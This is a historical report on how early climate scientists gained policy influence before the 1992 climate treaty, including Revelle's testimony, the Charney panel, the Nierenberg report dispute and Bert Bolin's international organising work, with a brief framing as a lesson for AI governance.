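# How Early Climate Scientists Moved from Research into Policy Roles

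## Who were the early climate scientists, and when did climate become a political issue?

Human-caused climate change was a research subject for about thirty years before governments began to negotiate over it. In the late 1950s a few chemists, oceanographers and meteorologists found that carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal and oil was building up in the air. Governments signed the first climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992. By then some of the early researchers had moved into policy roles, though others never did. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In the summer of 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at the US space agency NASA, had warned Congress about warming.

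People preparing for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, including research, ask about this history because they too are studying a problem before governments have decided how to handle it. They want to know whether the early climate researchers gained influence because they started early or because unplanned events led officials to seek advice.

### What scientists knew, and when

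Sunlight passes easily through air and warms the ground, which sends the energy back up as infrared radiation. Certain gases absorb this radiation, and the warmed air returns part of the energy to the surface. This greenhouse effect keeps the Earth far warmer than it would otherwise be. In 1856 Eunice Newton Foote, an American amateur, found that CO2 absorbs heat, but scientists ignored her note, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2024). In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall showed in the laboratory that water vapour and CO2 were among the gases responsible for the greenhouse effect. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius, in Stockholm, calculated that doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 5–6°C. This did not alarm him, because he was trying to explain the ice ages, and at the rate people were then burning coal a doubling would take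 about three thousand years.

Over the next half century, scientists learned almost nothing of value about global warming, according to *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Physics Today, 1997). A laboratory test around 1900 had suggested that the CO2 already in the air blocked all the infrared radiation it could, so adding more would make little difference. That inference was wrong, because heat escapes to space from the thin upper layers of the atmosphere, where extra CO2 matters however opaque the air below is. Most experts also assumed that the oceans would absorb whatever industry emitted. When Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, argued in 1938 that CO2 and temperatures were both already rising, few meteorologists believed him. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) includes his paper, which estimated that doubling CO2 would cause 2°C of warming, among the steps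 towards the modern theory.

Scientists answered both objections in the 1950s, with help from Cold War research money. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used better infrared data and a digital computer to calculate that doubling atmospheric CO2 would warm the planet by 3–4°C. A year later Roger Revelle, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess refuted the ocean argument. Seawater takes up CO2 quickly, but its chemistry makes it release most of the added gas, so the surface layer can absorb only about a tenth of what a simple calculation would suggest. Their explanation was hard to follow, and colleagues missed the point until Bolin and Erik Eriksson explained it clearly in 1959.

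Nobody yet had a reliable measurement of atmospheric CO2, so Revelle and Suess hired a young scientist, Charles David Keeling, to make one. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which 67 countries coordinated their research on the Earth, gave him the opportunity. Keeling later described it as the first organisational setting for studying atmospheric CO2 on a global scale. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Atmospheric CO2* dates the first sampling to 1957, at La Jolla in California and at the South Pole, and the first sampling on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa to 1958. The 1959 readings were already higher than those of the year before. The concentration rose from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 by 1979.

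To estimate how much warming rising CO2 would cause, scientists needed computer models, which calculate temperatures from the physics of the atmosphere. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at what is now the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government laboratory in Princeton, estimated in a 1967 paper that doubling CO2 would cause about 2°C of warming. Much of their advance came from how they treated water vapour. Warmer air holds more moisture, which is itself a greenhouse gas, so an initial warming causes more warming. Including this effect made the model's surface temperature almost twice as sensitive to CO2. The 1967 paper gave only a global average. By 1975 the pair had a model with regions, which produced somewhat more warming because, as GFDL (2021) explains, retreating snow uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight.

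In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust results like these. Nine scientists, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days that July. Bolin was one of the nine, and Manabe and Hansen were among those who supplied unpublished results. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues put the most probable warming for doubled CO2 near 3°C, with a probable error of ±1.5°C. They had looked for neglected processes that could make the warming negligible and found none, though they thought the oceans might delay it by several decades. Plass and even Arrhenius had reached figures not so far from this with much cruder physics, but by 1979 there were better reasons to believe the estimate.

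Helmut Landsberg, a veteran climatologist, wrote in 1970 that at worst the planet might warm by 2°C over four hundred years, while several researchers expected smoke and sulphate pollution to cool the Earth instead.

### The researchers and the bodies they worked through

In this report, an early climate scientist is anyone who worked in the field before 1985. The cut-off separates people who took up the subject while most senior politicians ignored it from people who could already see that it mattered to governments. The field was small, and scientists published only about 75 papers on climate change worldwide in 1975, according to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026).

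Few of the early climate scientists had trained in climate science, because it hardly existed as a discipline. *Climate Science* (Heymann, Achermann and colleagues, 2018) describes early twentieth-century climatology as a branch of geography whose practitioners mapped regional climates and assumed they were stable. Physicists and modellers displaced them after about 1950. Bolin had worked on the mathematics of atmospheric circulation before turning to CO2, and Revelle had worked on ocean chemistry. Plass did his CO2 calculation as a diversion from weapons work.

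Three international bodies gave early climate scientists somewhere to meet. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) brought together academies and scientific societies and was independent of governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is a United Nations agency made up of national weather services, so its members represent their governments. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) grew out of a 1972 conference in Stockholm and was charged with monitoring the global environment. Together they sponsored what Warrilow (2017) calls the first truly international scientific assessment of climate change, at Villach, Austria, in 1985. In 1986, each nominated two experts to a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG).

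The IPCC soon overtook that group. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the panel's beginnings, distinguishes international assessments, which gather scientists from many countries, from intergovernmental ones, whose members are states. In an intergovernmental assessment the states nominate the scientists, so scientific merit may not be the main reason for choosing someone.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
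| 1957 | The International Geophysical Year begins, and Keeling's programme takes its first CO2 samples |
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald publish their estimate; WMO and ICSU launch a joint Global Atmospheric Research Programme |
| 1972 | The UN holds its Stockholm conference on the environment, which leads to UNEP |
| 1979 | The Charney panel reports; more than 300 experts attend the first World Climate Conference in Geneva |
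| 1985 | Twenty nations sign a framework treaty on the ozone layer; scientists meet at Villach in October |
| 1986 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU set up the AGGG |
| 1987 | Governments agree in Montreal to restrict chemicals that destroy ozone |
| 1988 | Heat and drought strike North America; Hansen testifies; a conference in Toronto calls for cuts in emissions; WMO and UNEP create the IPCC |
| 1990 | The IPCC publishes its first report |
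| 1991 | Treaty negotiations begin |
| 1992 | Governments sign the framework convention in Rio de Janeiro |

The convention took effect in 1994. Bodansky (2005), in *The International Climate Change Regime*, likens it to a constitution for everything governments have since agreed on climate. Although its contents disappointed some people, Bodansky (2011), in *Prologue to the Climate Change Convention*, is struck mainly by how fast the issue developed after Villach.

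### Why the usual dividing line is 1985 to 1988

Most accounts say climate changed from a scientific question to a political one in those three years. Whether they are right depends on what counts as being "on the agenda". In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) considers an issue to be on the international political agenda when it has the attention of national leaders or other high-level officials. Scientists coordinating research across borders do not meet this test, and neither does a UN resolution that governments ignore.

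Climate change would have failed that test for most of the early 1980s but passed it by the end of 1988. By then, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher had called global warming a key issue in a speech to the Royal Society, Norway's prime minister had attended the Toronto conference, and governments were sending official representatives to the IPCC.

New science explains rather little about when climate became a political issue. Franz argues that the scientists at Villach drew new political conclusions from findings that had changed little. Allan's annotated bibliography, *The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem* (2014), reports three further causes from Bodansky's work: a small group of scientists around Bolin who publicised what they knew, general concern about the environment, heightened by the discovery of the ozone hole, and the North American heat wave and drought of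 1988.

Other historians put the first political contact earlier. Allan himself thinks the relevant history has to start with the basic science of the 1960s and 1970s, and he cites a study by David Hart and David Victor of how elite American scientists brought climate research into government between 1957 and 1974. Later events also support an earlier date: the UN General Assembly asked WMO to study climate change in 1974, and Charney's panel was responding to a White House request. Even *Phase I The Politics of Making Climate Mitigation a Policy Area* (2026), which stresses how few people outside narrow scientific communities recognised the issue before the 1970s, is compatible with some political activity at least ten years before Villach.

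The two datings conflict less than they seem to. Scientists did talk to governments before 1985, through hearings, reports and other channels, but they mostly asked for more research. The officials they persuaded tended to be junior and, according to the American Institute of Physics, had little influence on their superiors. In the second half of the 1980s, scientists began asking for limits on emissions, and prime ministers and cabinet members began to hear them. So 1985 to 1988 is a fair date for when climate gained political attention, but it is too late for when scientists first had contact with governments.

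### Roles, attention and decisions

Saying that a scientist "had influence" can mean that the scientist held a policy role, was listened to, or changed a decision. A policy role is a formal place in policymaking: a government post, a seat on an official advisory panel or, at its briefest, an appearance as a witness before a legislature. Being listened to means that people with power take the advice seriously. This can happen without a formal role, and a witness can testify to a committee that has stopped paying attention. Changing a decision means that a government did something it would not otherwise have done. This is by far the hardest to show, because it requires judging what would have happened anyway.

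The 1988 Toronto conference attracted a great deal of publicity, and politicians at the highest level began to take notice of greenhouse gases. Its participants asked the world to cut emissions by about 20% from the 1988 level by 2005, but by then emissions had risen by more than a third.

We need a few more terms to explain how a scientist came to have any of these. Prior expertise is the knowledge, reputation, contacts and organising experience that a person had before the issue became political. Bolin, for example, had been working on CO2 for more than 25 years when the Villach meeting opened. From 1968 to 1971 he had also chaired the organising committee of the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, where much of the job was getting scientists from different countries and disciplines to understand one another. Later events are developments outside the researchers' control that raised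 the demand for their advice. One was the drought of 1988, which worried the American public just when scientists had a warning to give.

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work in a person's absence. Revelle and Suess worked out how fast CO2 passes between the air and the sea, but other researchers independently reached much the same conclusions, so that part of their work was highly replaceable. Keeling was harder to replace. Most scientists of the time thought measurements as exact as his were irrelevant and the instruments too expensive, so he needed luck as well as conviction. The American Institute of Physics estimates that without funding from the Geophysical Year, the discovery that CO2 was rising might have come a decade or more later.

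## What did climate scientists achieve in policy before 1985?

Roger Revelle testified to Congress that rising carbon dioxide might bring severe climate shocks within the next century. He had come to Washington to raise money for geophysics in general, as part of the campaign that led to the International Geophysical Year. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of Washington's dealings with climate science, he had gone to officials and journalists even before he published his results.

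In the nearly thirty years between that testimony and the Villach meeting, American scientists gave much the same warning to the staff of several presidents and to many congressional committees. They received research funding, though not always much.

### The warnings of the 1960s

Keeling's record of rising CO2 kept a few officials interested through the 1960s. The idea that government should act on the problem dates from 1963, when Keeling and a handful of other experts met at a conference of the Conservation Foundation, a private organization. They warned that CO2 would double over the next century and could warm the world by about 4°C, with serious coastal flooding. They asked only for steadier research funding, a National Academy of Sciences committee on atmospheric change, and continued support for Keeling's measurements, whose funding was in doubt.

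Two years later the warning reached the White House. A subpanel of leading climate experts, part of the environmental panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, told Lyndon Johnson that CO2 might cause "marked changes in climate" that no local or even national effort could control. The subject was one item on a long list of environmental problems, many of which looked more urgent. In 1966 an Academy panel, responding to a similar government request, saw no cause for dire warnings but thought the CO2 build-up needed watching. It mainly recommended that the government spend more on research.

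The first panel was an Environmental Pollution Panel and the second a Panel on Weather and Climate Modification, which mostly meant rainmaking. Warming was not the main subject of either. Both noticed that nobody in Washington was responsible for the climate, and the 1966 panel wrote that the subject had "no single natural advocate in the Federal structure". Federal agencies spent about $50 million a year on meteorological research, of which a few percent, perhaps $2 million, went to climate change.

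*Climate Change in Congressional Hearings* (Johnson, 2016), a review of hearings and policy reports from 1950 to 1980, also finds that scientists were warning policymakers about climate change in the 1950s. It dates the first organised opposition from industry to the 1960s.

### What Congress knew before the Clean Air Act

Lawyers later asked how widely these warnings had spread by 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Act covers greenhouse gases, though it remarked that the study of climate change was "in its infancy" in 1970. In 2022 the Court decided that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress before they regulate matters of vast economic and political significance. What senators understood about climate change in 1970 may therefore affect what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can do today.

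Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues (2023) searched the archives for *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* and concluded that the Court had been misled about the history. They argue that by 1970 scientists had established that CO2 from fossil fuels could alter the climate with destructive effects, and had told Congress and the executive branch so at length. In July 1970 John Whitaker, an aide to President Nixon, received a draft chapter on how people were accidentally changing the climate and called the problem "particularly hairy". Russell Train, who chaired the new Council on Environmental Quality, testified to a Senate subcommittee that CO2 and dust could have dramatic long-term effects on the world's temperature. Senator Edmund Muskie, introducing the bill on the Senate floor, warned that unchecked air pollution would "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic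 changes".

By this point, the government had almost certainly heard the warnings about climate change. One of Nixon's top advisers had written in 1969 that warming might raise the sea by ten feet by the next century: "Goodbye New York. Goodbye Washington, for that matter."

It is less clear whether many politicians cared about CO2. Oreskes and colleagues wrote partly to inform the reading of a statute, so they collected evidence that politicians were aware of CO2, which doesn't show how much it mattered to them compared with smog. Naylor (2023) is more doubtful in *The Bryson synthesis*, a study of how climate entered American politics in the 1970s. At oversight hearings in November 1972, officials of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency Nixon created in 1970 to combine ocean and weather research, occasionally mentioned "inadvertent weather modification",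 but no member of Congress asked about it. The American Institute of Physics likewise attributes the environmental laws of the period to public anger about polluted rivers and air. These accounts are compatible, since a senator could know about CO2 and still vote for the Clean Air Act because of smog.

### Separate streams

A warning about the climate had reached the president by 1965 but changed little. Hart and Victor offered an explanation in their 1993 study of US research policy on the greenhouse effect.

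Hart and Victor started from the "garbage can" model, which comes from the study of organisations. In this model, problems, remedies and people with time to spare move around more or less independently, and decisions result when they happen to meet, rather than from experts identifying a problem, officials comparing remedies and politicians choosing one. Hart and Victor applied the model to three streams: science, policy (the programmes and proposals that agencies and committees are working on) and politics (elections, public moods and crises). These streams normally develop separately, so a better measurement of CO2 advances the science without changing policy or politics.

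The streams occasionally meet when an event makes officials receptive for a while to an idea they would otherwise have ignored. This limited period is called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur is someone who has invested effort in getting a proposal adopted and is ready when the window opens. In Hart and Victor's case, the entrepreneurs were scientific élites, the senior people who sat on panels and ran institutions. They won government support for research and also shaped what ordinary scientists wanted to study.

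The study follows two research programmes. Revelle and Keeling worked on the carbon cycle, which is how carbon moves between air, sea and living things, while Manabe and Charney worked on atmospheric modelling. Hart and Victor found that the leaders of these programmes tried three political strategies, which Hart describes more fully in a companion paper, *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy* (1992).

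The leaders first sought professional autonomy. They tried to build institutions at home and abroad where they could direct money to their own priorities, and they defended the research as a contribution to knowledge. One American example is the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which Congress established in 1960 with 14 member universities. Abroad, Bolin helped to organise the Global Atmospheric Research Programme. *Science diplomacy and politics* (Heymann, 2025) lists the programme's primary goals as better weather forecasting and the study of climatic change, pursued through international observation of the atmosphere.

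Agencies and congressional factions were quarrelling over who should control rainmaking and other weather modification, and scientists offered to support whichever side would commit to climate research. This is why people worried about the greenhouse effect so often called it "inadvertent climate modification". By the early 1970s the National Science Foundation was spending almost as much on weather modification as on all other atmospheric science, and some of that money might be diverted to climate research. But the label also made warming sound like another by-product of progress, a kind of smog that engineers could deal with if it ever became annoying.

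Around 1970, climate scientists took up the language of the environmental movement to make their subject look relevant to a different set of agencies. The movement was slow to take an interest in climate change. When the Sierra Club surveyed its local groups in 1976, they ranked climate change low, if they mentioned it at all.

Hart and Victor conclude that the scientists changed strategy mainly because of events in policy and politics, and much less because of their findings. The history fits this fairly well. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened Congress into spending more on science just when geophysicists wanted institutions, farmers' hopes of rain brought money into weather modification, and the first Earth Day in 1970 showed how many Americans wanted something done about pollution. The first effort to present global climate change as a significant policy concern fits less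 well. It was made at a month-long workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970 and a conference in Stockholm in 1971, and the American Institute of Physics attributes it to new data and calculations, which had persuaded scientists that the climate could change far sooner than they had believed. Possibly the scientists wanted to be heard because of their findings, and the environmental movement influenced how they put their case.

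Hart judged that none of the three strategies was particularly successful and that others might have worked better. He thought the scientists had done what seemed natural to them, and that more deliberate planning would have been possible and useful. His judgment may be a little harsh on the first strategy. NCAR's budget had a line for modelling from the beginning, so the expensive computer work continued year after year without anyone having to defend it. The strategy did nothing to limit emissions, but hardly anyone was trying to do that in 1965.

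### Food prices and the National Climate Program Act

Rising food prices gave climate scientists their next opening. Drought in West Africa's Sahel lasted from 1968 to 1973 and killed somewhere between 18,000 and 500,000 people. A poor Soviet harvest in 1972 coincided with secretive purchases of American wheat equal to about 30% of a normal US crop. That autumn, heavy rain left American soybeans and corn rotting in the fields. Naylor shows that the public first noticed the Sahel because of the suffering, the Soviet harvest because of suspicions about the grain deals, and the wet autumn because groceries were getting more expensive, rather than because of climate change.

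In October 1973 Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin, told a Senate subcommittee that all three were signs of a lasting change in the climate. Hubert Humphrey, the former vice president, heard the argument there for the first time, seven months after opening an inquiry into the cost of living. Less than a year earlier, NOAA officials had mentioned the subject to Congress and got no response. Food prices had changed much more than the science in those eleven months, which makes this one of the clearest early examples of a policy window.

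Bryson's colleagues thought he claimed far more than the evidence supported, and according to the American Institute of Physics, they detested his zeal for entering policy debates. Naylor thinks that by breaking a taboo on bold public predictions, Bryson drew other scientists into public argument, including some who wanted to correct him.

It was also unclear whether the climate was supposed to be warming or cooling. In 1972, several scientists wrote to Nixon after agreeing at a workshop that the next ice age might begin within their lifetimes. In 1974, a government panel reported that a sudden freeze was possible but unlikely. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) found that there was never a consensus on cooling and that warming dominated the scientific literature even then. But politicians were responding to famine and bad harvests,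 so a scientist worried about CO2 had to make use of an interest that had little to do with CO2.

In 1974 Nixon's Domestic Council proposed a national climate programme. In May 1976 a congressional committee held the first hearings mainly on climate change, and members of Congress introduced six climate bills in 1977 and six more in 1978. Scientists wanted a well-funded research programme. Legislators of both parties wanted climate services of immediate economic use to states and localities, and the Carter administration resisted before giving way. Carter signed the National Climate Program Act late in 1978, four years after the proposal.

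The Act created a National Climate Program Office inside NOAA, with a weak mandate, low status and a budget of a few million dollars. The office could coordinate little because each agency could still submit its own budget. The Department of Energy, which had spent $1.5 million on CO2 research in 1977 and asked for as much as $30 million a year, fared better than the office that was supposed to lead. Legislators then lost interest. They introduced no climate bills in 1979 and no more than one a year until the late 1980s.

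### The Charney report and synthetic fuels

By then the energy crisis had connected climate science more directly with politics. Carter wanted the country to burn more coal and, in July 1979, proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuels from coal and shale. These synthetic fuels release more CO2 than the oil they replace. In 1977 an Academy panel chaired by Revelle had warned of a possible 6°C of warming and urged "a lively sense of urgency" about research, but it recommended no change in energy policy.

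The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald led a climate study by the JASONs, a group of scientists who usually advised the government on defence. The group expected doubled CO2 to warm the planet by 2–3°C and the poles by 10°C, but concluded that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". Speaking for himself, MacDonald then went further, attacking synthetic fuel subsidies in the *Washington Post* and advocating a carbon tax.

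Accounts of how this led to the Charney report differ. The American Institute of Physics describes a campaign of briefings that Rafe Pomerance, a Friends of the Earth lobbyist, arranged for MacDonald. The briefings reached Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, who then turned to the Academy. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) gives more weight to the newspaper article. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whom the West German chancellor had recently warned about CO2, read it and asked the Academy's president for guidance. Both routes may well have mattered, and both began with MacDonald.

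Charney had little time, so he confined his panel to the question of how well anyone could estimate the warming from a given rise in CO2. The panel's 3°C estimate became famous. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in his introduction to the report, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." That sentence also became famous, and people often wrongly credit it to the panel. The panel itself said that the social consequences were outside its competence.

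Colleagues were less impressed by the report at first than its later reputation suggests. In October 1979 the Climate Research Board complained of "hurried and irregular procedures" and disliked that outsiders treated the study as the board's own position. Many climate scientists still thought the models were incomplete. One scientist recalled that an official said "Get back to me in forty-nine" after hearing about a 1979 report on warming and being told that the trouble might arrive in fifty years.

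The administration continued to back synthetic fuels. In April 1980 Press reacted angrily to a draft from the Council on Environmental Quality, which he thought exaggerated the danger, and the council did not publish it until January 1981. In June 1980 Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which set a target of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. To satisfy Ribicoff and other worried members, Congress had added a clause requiring the Academy to make a comprehensive study of CO2. The scientists' access had won them another study, but the same law subsidised fuels that some of them had warned against.

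*A History of Unsustainability* (Loetscher, 2022) is a dissertation on how presidents and their science advisers received climate research between 1957 and 1992. Loetscher argues that the executive branch had the facts in report after report and chose to ignore them. Press's reaction supports her view. But before 1980 the scientists' official reports mostly proposed research, so the government had few proposals for cutting emissions to refuse. MacDonald and a few others wanted more, but the panels they sat on repeatedly called action on emissions premature.

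### Two reports in one week

In October 1983 the Academy published *Changing Climate*, the nearly 500-page study that Congress had ordered. The study committee's chairman was William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where Keeling worked. Two days before the Academy's report came out, the EPA had released *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Steven Seidel and Dale Keyes.

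| | *Changing Climate* (National Academy) | *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* (EPA) |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 doubles | Around 2070 | By 2060 |
| Warming | Probably in the lower part of the 1.5–4.5°C range for doubled CO2 | About 2°C by 2040, more than 5°C by 2100 |
| Sea level | Up about 70 cm over the next hundred years | Up 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| Energy policy | No immediate change; more research, including on alternative fuels | No feasible option would make much difference; more research on adapting |

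Much of the Academy's caution came from its forecast of emissions. Earlier forecasters had often assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing at about 4.3% a year, which would double CO2 by 2035. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist on the committee, instead assigned low, medium and high values to many variables, such as population growth and the ease of replacing carbon fuels. He then ran a model with different combinations of these values to estimate how probable each level of emissions was. In the middle of his range, CO2 doubled 35 years later than in the earlier forecasts.

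The two reports differed sharply in tone but nearly agreed on policy. Seidel and Keyes found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference. The ban would cut the warming by 2100 from about 5°C to 3.5°C, but they thought it economically and politically impossible. Nierenberg called for "concern, but not panic", and his committee wrote that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". Joseph Smagorinsky, who wrote the Academy's chapter on models, accused the EPA of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The Reagan administration cited the Academy's report as proof that the EPA had exaggerated.

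### Did Nierenberg steer his committee?

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that Nierenberg rewrote the summary and conclusions of the committee's report to play down the physical scientists' worries. In their account, scientists were moving by 1980 towards a consensus for limiting CO2, but Nierenberg was a conservative who expected people to adapt to any change in climate. They wrote that he relied on the committee's two economists, Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling, and took the most reassuring view wherever there was doubt. The charge was easy to believe because Nierenberg later opposed climate policy.

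The 2010 reply by Nierenberg and colleagues draws on the committee's minutes and letters. They point out that Suomi picked Nierenberg to lead the work in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election, when Democrats held the White House and Congress. Congress itself had asked for a study of economic and social effects, which is reason enough to have economists on the committee. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, wrote the summary chapter, with some editing by Nierenberg. Most of the reassuring passages can be matched to the scientists' own chapters. Revelle forecast 70 cm of sea-level rise, where earlier studies had estimated 144 to 217 cm, and a separate panel of scientists inferred from past temperatures that warming might fall in the lower part of the range.

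They also looked at the anonymous reviews of the draft. All but two of the outside reviewers thought its balance was about right. One complained that the committee had missed a chance to calm people down. The other, nuclear energy expert Alvin Weinberg, objected that the draft conveyed an impression of "let's cool it" and wanted it to promote nuclear power. Oreskes, Conway and Shindell had discussed only Weinberg's review.

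There are also reasons to treat the reply with some care. Its first author, Nicolas Nierenberg, shares the chairman's surname and gives the Nierenberg Foundation as his address. Its archival sources are largely the chairman's own papers. Nicolas Nierenberg and his co-authors could not find the exact draft that reviewers saw, or the committee's written response to them. One of their main witnesses, John Perry, was the committee's executive secretary and so was defending his own work when he recalled in 2007 that nobody had raised explicit objections.

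Even so, the documents favour them on the narrow question. If the chairman had forced his views on members such as Revelle, three years of minutes should show some protest, and the preface, which went out over the committee's names, states that no major dissents emerged. There is also little evidence that the consensus for action he is supposed to have suppressed existed in 1980. None of this lessens the report's political effect. Loetscher argues that the administration used the apparent disagreement between the two reports to justify delay, which officials could do whether or not anyone had steered the report.

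### What the scientists had by 1984

Researchers had gained a good deal since Revelle's testimony. Federal money for meteorological research rose sixfold, after inflation, between 1958 and 1967, and universities opened new departments of meteorology, though mainly because airlines, television stations and the armed forces wanted forecasters. After that the growth slowed. In 1975 an Academy committee estimated that the federal government spent less than $20 million a year on climate research, and asked it to double that amount and then double it again by 1980. Funding increased but stopped growing in 1980, when Congress was trying to balance the budget.

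In 1981, Reagan's officials planned deep cuts to CO2 research. Scientists supported Revelle's former student, Representative Al Gore, who helped organise hearings that embarrassed the administration in the press. The hearings averted the worst of the cuts, though some important programmes ended abruptly. The fight also brought leading climate scientists, environmentalists and Democratic politicians into an alliance that had not existed in the 1960s.

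The institutions mostly survived. NCAR and NOAA continued to run climate models, which they could check against satellite measurements. In 1983 NASA set up an Earth System Sciences Committee, where agency officials and scientists from different disciplines negotiated a common programme. By then, a group of scientists had learned how to run such organisations. Robert White, for example, had headed the Weather Bureau and then NOAA, represented the United States at international meetings and chaired the Climate Research Board. The American Institute of Physics credits years of unglamorous work by people like him with securing funding for climate research and organising it.

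Climate scientists achieved nothing on emissions before 1985. No American law or regulation limited CO2, and no administration had proposed one. Atmospheric scientists could influence Congress in those years, as they did in 1977, when it restricted the spray-can chemicals that damage the ozone layer only a few years after researchers discovered the danger. But spray cans were a small part of the economy. An energy official said during the Carter administration that if CO2 turned out to be as serious as people feared, "we'll have to restructure our entire fossil fuel program."

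## How did Bert Bolin and his colleagues build an international policy network?

Bert Bolin, who had started out in weather forecasting, learned how the international scientific bodies worked while American climate scientists were trying to persuade Washington. These bodies could bring together researchers from dozens of countries and send a report to the heads of UN agencies, though they could not limit emissions. By 1987, Bolin was one of about ten people who organised the meetings and wrote the reports that informed many governments about climate science.

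### From weather forecasts to committee work

Bolin studied meteorology in Stockholm under Carl-Gustaf Rossby, the leading Swedish meteorologist of the time. In 1950 he went for a year to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Jule Charney, the mathematician John von Neumann and others were making the first weather forecasts by computer. Stockholm University's short biography, *Bert Bolin*, gives that date, while Heymann puts the visit in 1951. Bolin learned the methods from which climate models later developed, and he and Charney became friends. According to his obituary in The Independent (2008), he was already known as a pioneer of computer forecasting in the 1950s.

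Rossby gave Bolin administrative work early in his career. Bolin took charge of the journal *Tellus* and ran Rossby's institute while Rossby was on sabbatical in 1956. When Rossby died suddenly the next year, Bolin, then in his early thirties, became the institute's director.

Rossby had also advised Bolin to study the carbon cycle, which led to his 1959 paper with Eriksson on CO2 and the oceans, published in a memorial volume for Rossby. The paper gave Bolin standing in a second field, the study of how carbon and other elements move between air, water, soil and living things. This probably made him more acceptable later as chairman of committees that included biologists and chemists as well as meteorologists.

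Bolin learned most about organising from the Global Atmospheric Research Programme. President Kennedy had called for international cooperation on weather prediction in a 1961 speech to the UN, and the next year the General Assembly invited ICSU, the non-governmental science council, to plan the research. ICSU was a complicated hierarchy of unions, associations and commissions, several of which wanted the job. In November 1963 it created a committee on atmospheric science with Bolin as chairman and invited four unions and five associations to nominate members. Bolin thought the committee was far too large, and he wrote to a friend that the formal difficulties of working through such a hierarchy "are just unbelievable".

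Heymann uses Bolin's letters to reconstruct how Bolin got around these difficulties. Bolin held the committee's first meeting at WMO headquarters, because he needed WMO's support. He went to Moscow to talk to Soviet scientists and sent one of them copies of all his important letters. In Florence in May 1964, he persuaded the committee to endorse an American research plan based largely on Charney's ideas. He then persuaded it to propose that a new working group under ICSU's space research committee, again chaired by Bolin, replace it. The space committee, which was meeting in Florence the same week, agreed within days.

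The manoeuvre only half succeeded, because ICSU accepted the abolition but insisted that the work stay under its geophysics union. The union's president was unhappy with Bolin's solution but trusted him, and together they chose most of the new committee's members. Reginald Sutcliffe, a British meteorologist, complained that this would let "certain enthusiasts" pursue their own programmes instead of encouraging atmospheric science more broadly. He had a point, but the small committee got the work done. It met only three times in three years and left the planning to working groups led by Charney and Bolin. ICSU and WMO launched the programme in October 1967.

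By then Bolin knew how to get organisations that disagreed to reach a decision, and he had allies in Geneva, Moscow and Washington. One was Thomas Malone, an American science administrator who was his committee's secretary. The programme later gave Bolin more contacts than most scientists have. Its Global Weather Experiment of 1979 involved over 140 countries, according to the International Science Council, ICSU's successor. Heymann warns, however, that there are no other archives to check Bolin's letters against, and that the letters may understate the roles of the many other people involved.

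In the 1970s and 1980s Bolin also edited four volumes on the cycles of elements for ICSU's Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), which publishes reviews of environmental research. This work introduced him to ecologists and soil scientists, whom a meteorologist might otherwise rarely have met. It also gave him practice in getting specialists from several disciplines to produce a joint account of what they knew, a task similar to preparing a climate assessment.

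### Tolba's commission

In June 1982 a Swedish diplomat, Göte Svensson, arranged for Bolin to meet Mostafa Tolba in Stockholm. Tolba, an Egyptian plant pathologist, had run UNEP since 1975 and had spent several years using scientific evidence to press governments for a treaty on the ozone layer. The meeting led UNEP to commission Bolin's department to write a full review of the greenhouse effect. *Enter the Earth System*, a chapter in a history of Stockholm's part in environmental governance, describes this as an early sign of an alliance between scientists and international organisations. Its account of the meeting comes from Bolin's memoir.

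Bolin gained a sponsor in Tolba, who had a budget and wanted to act on the findings. Few others were in a hurry to act. In November 1982 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences asked 35 experts to choose the environmental priorities of the decade. They put climate change among their ten subjects for research but left it off their list of the ten most pressing management problems, which included river basins and germs from human waste.

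Bolin wrote and edited the review with Bo Döös, Jill Jaeger and Richard Warrick. SCOPE published the roughly 500-page review in 1986, but its findings were ready in time for the conference that UNEP, WMO and ICSU held at Villach in October 1985.

### What the scientists concluded at Villach

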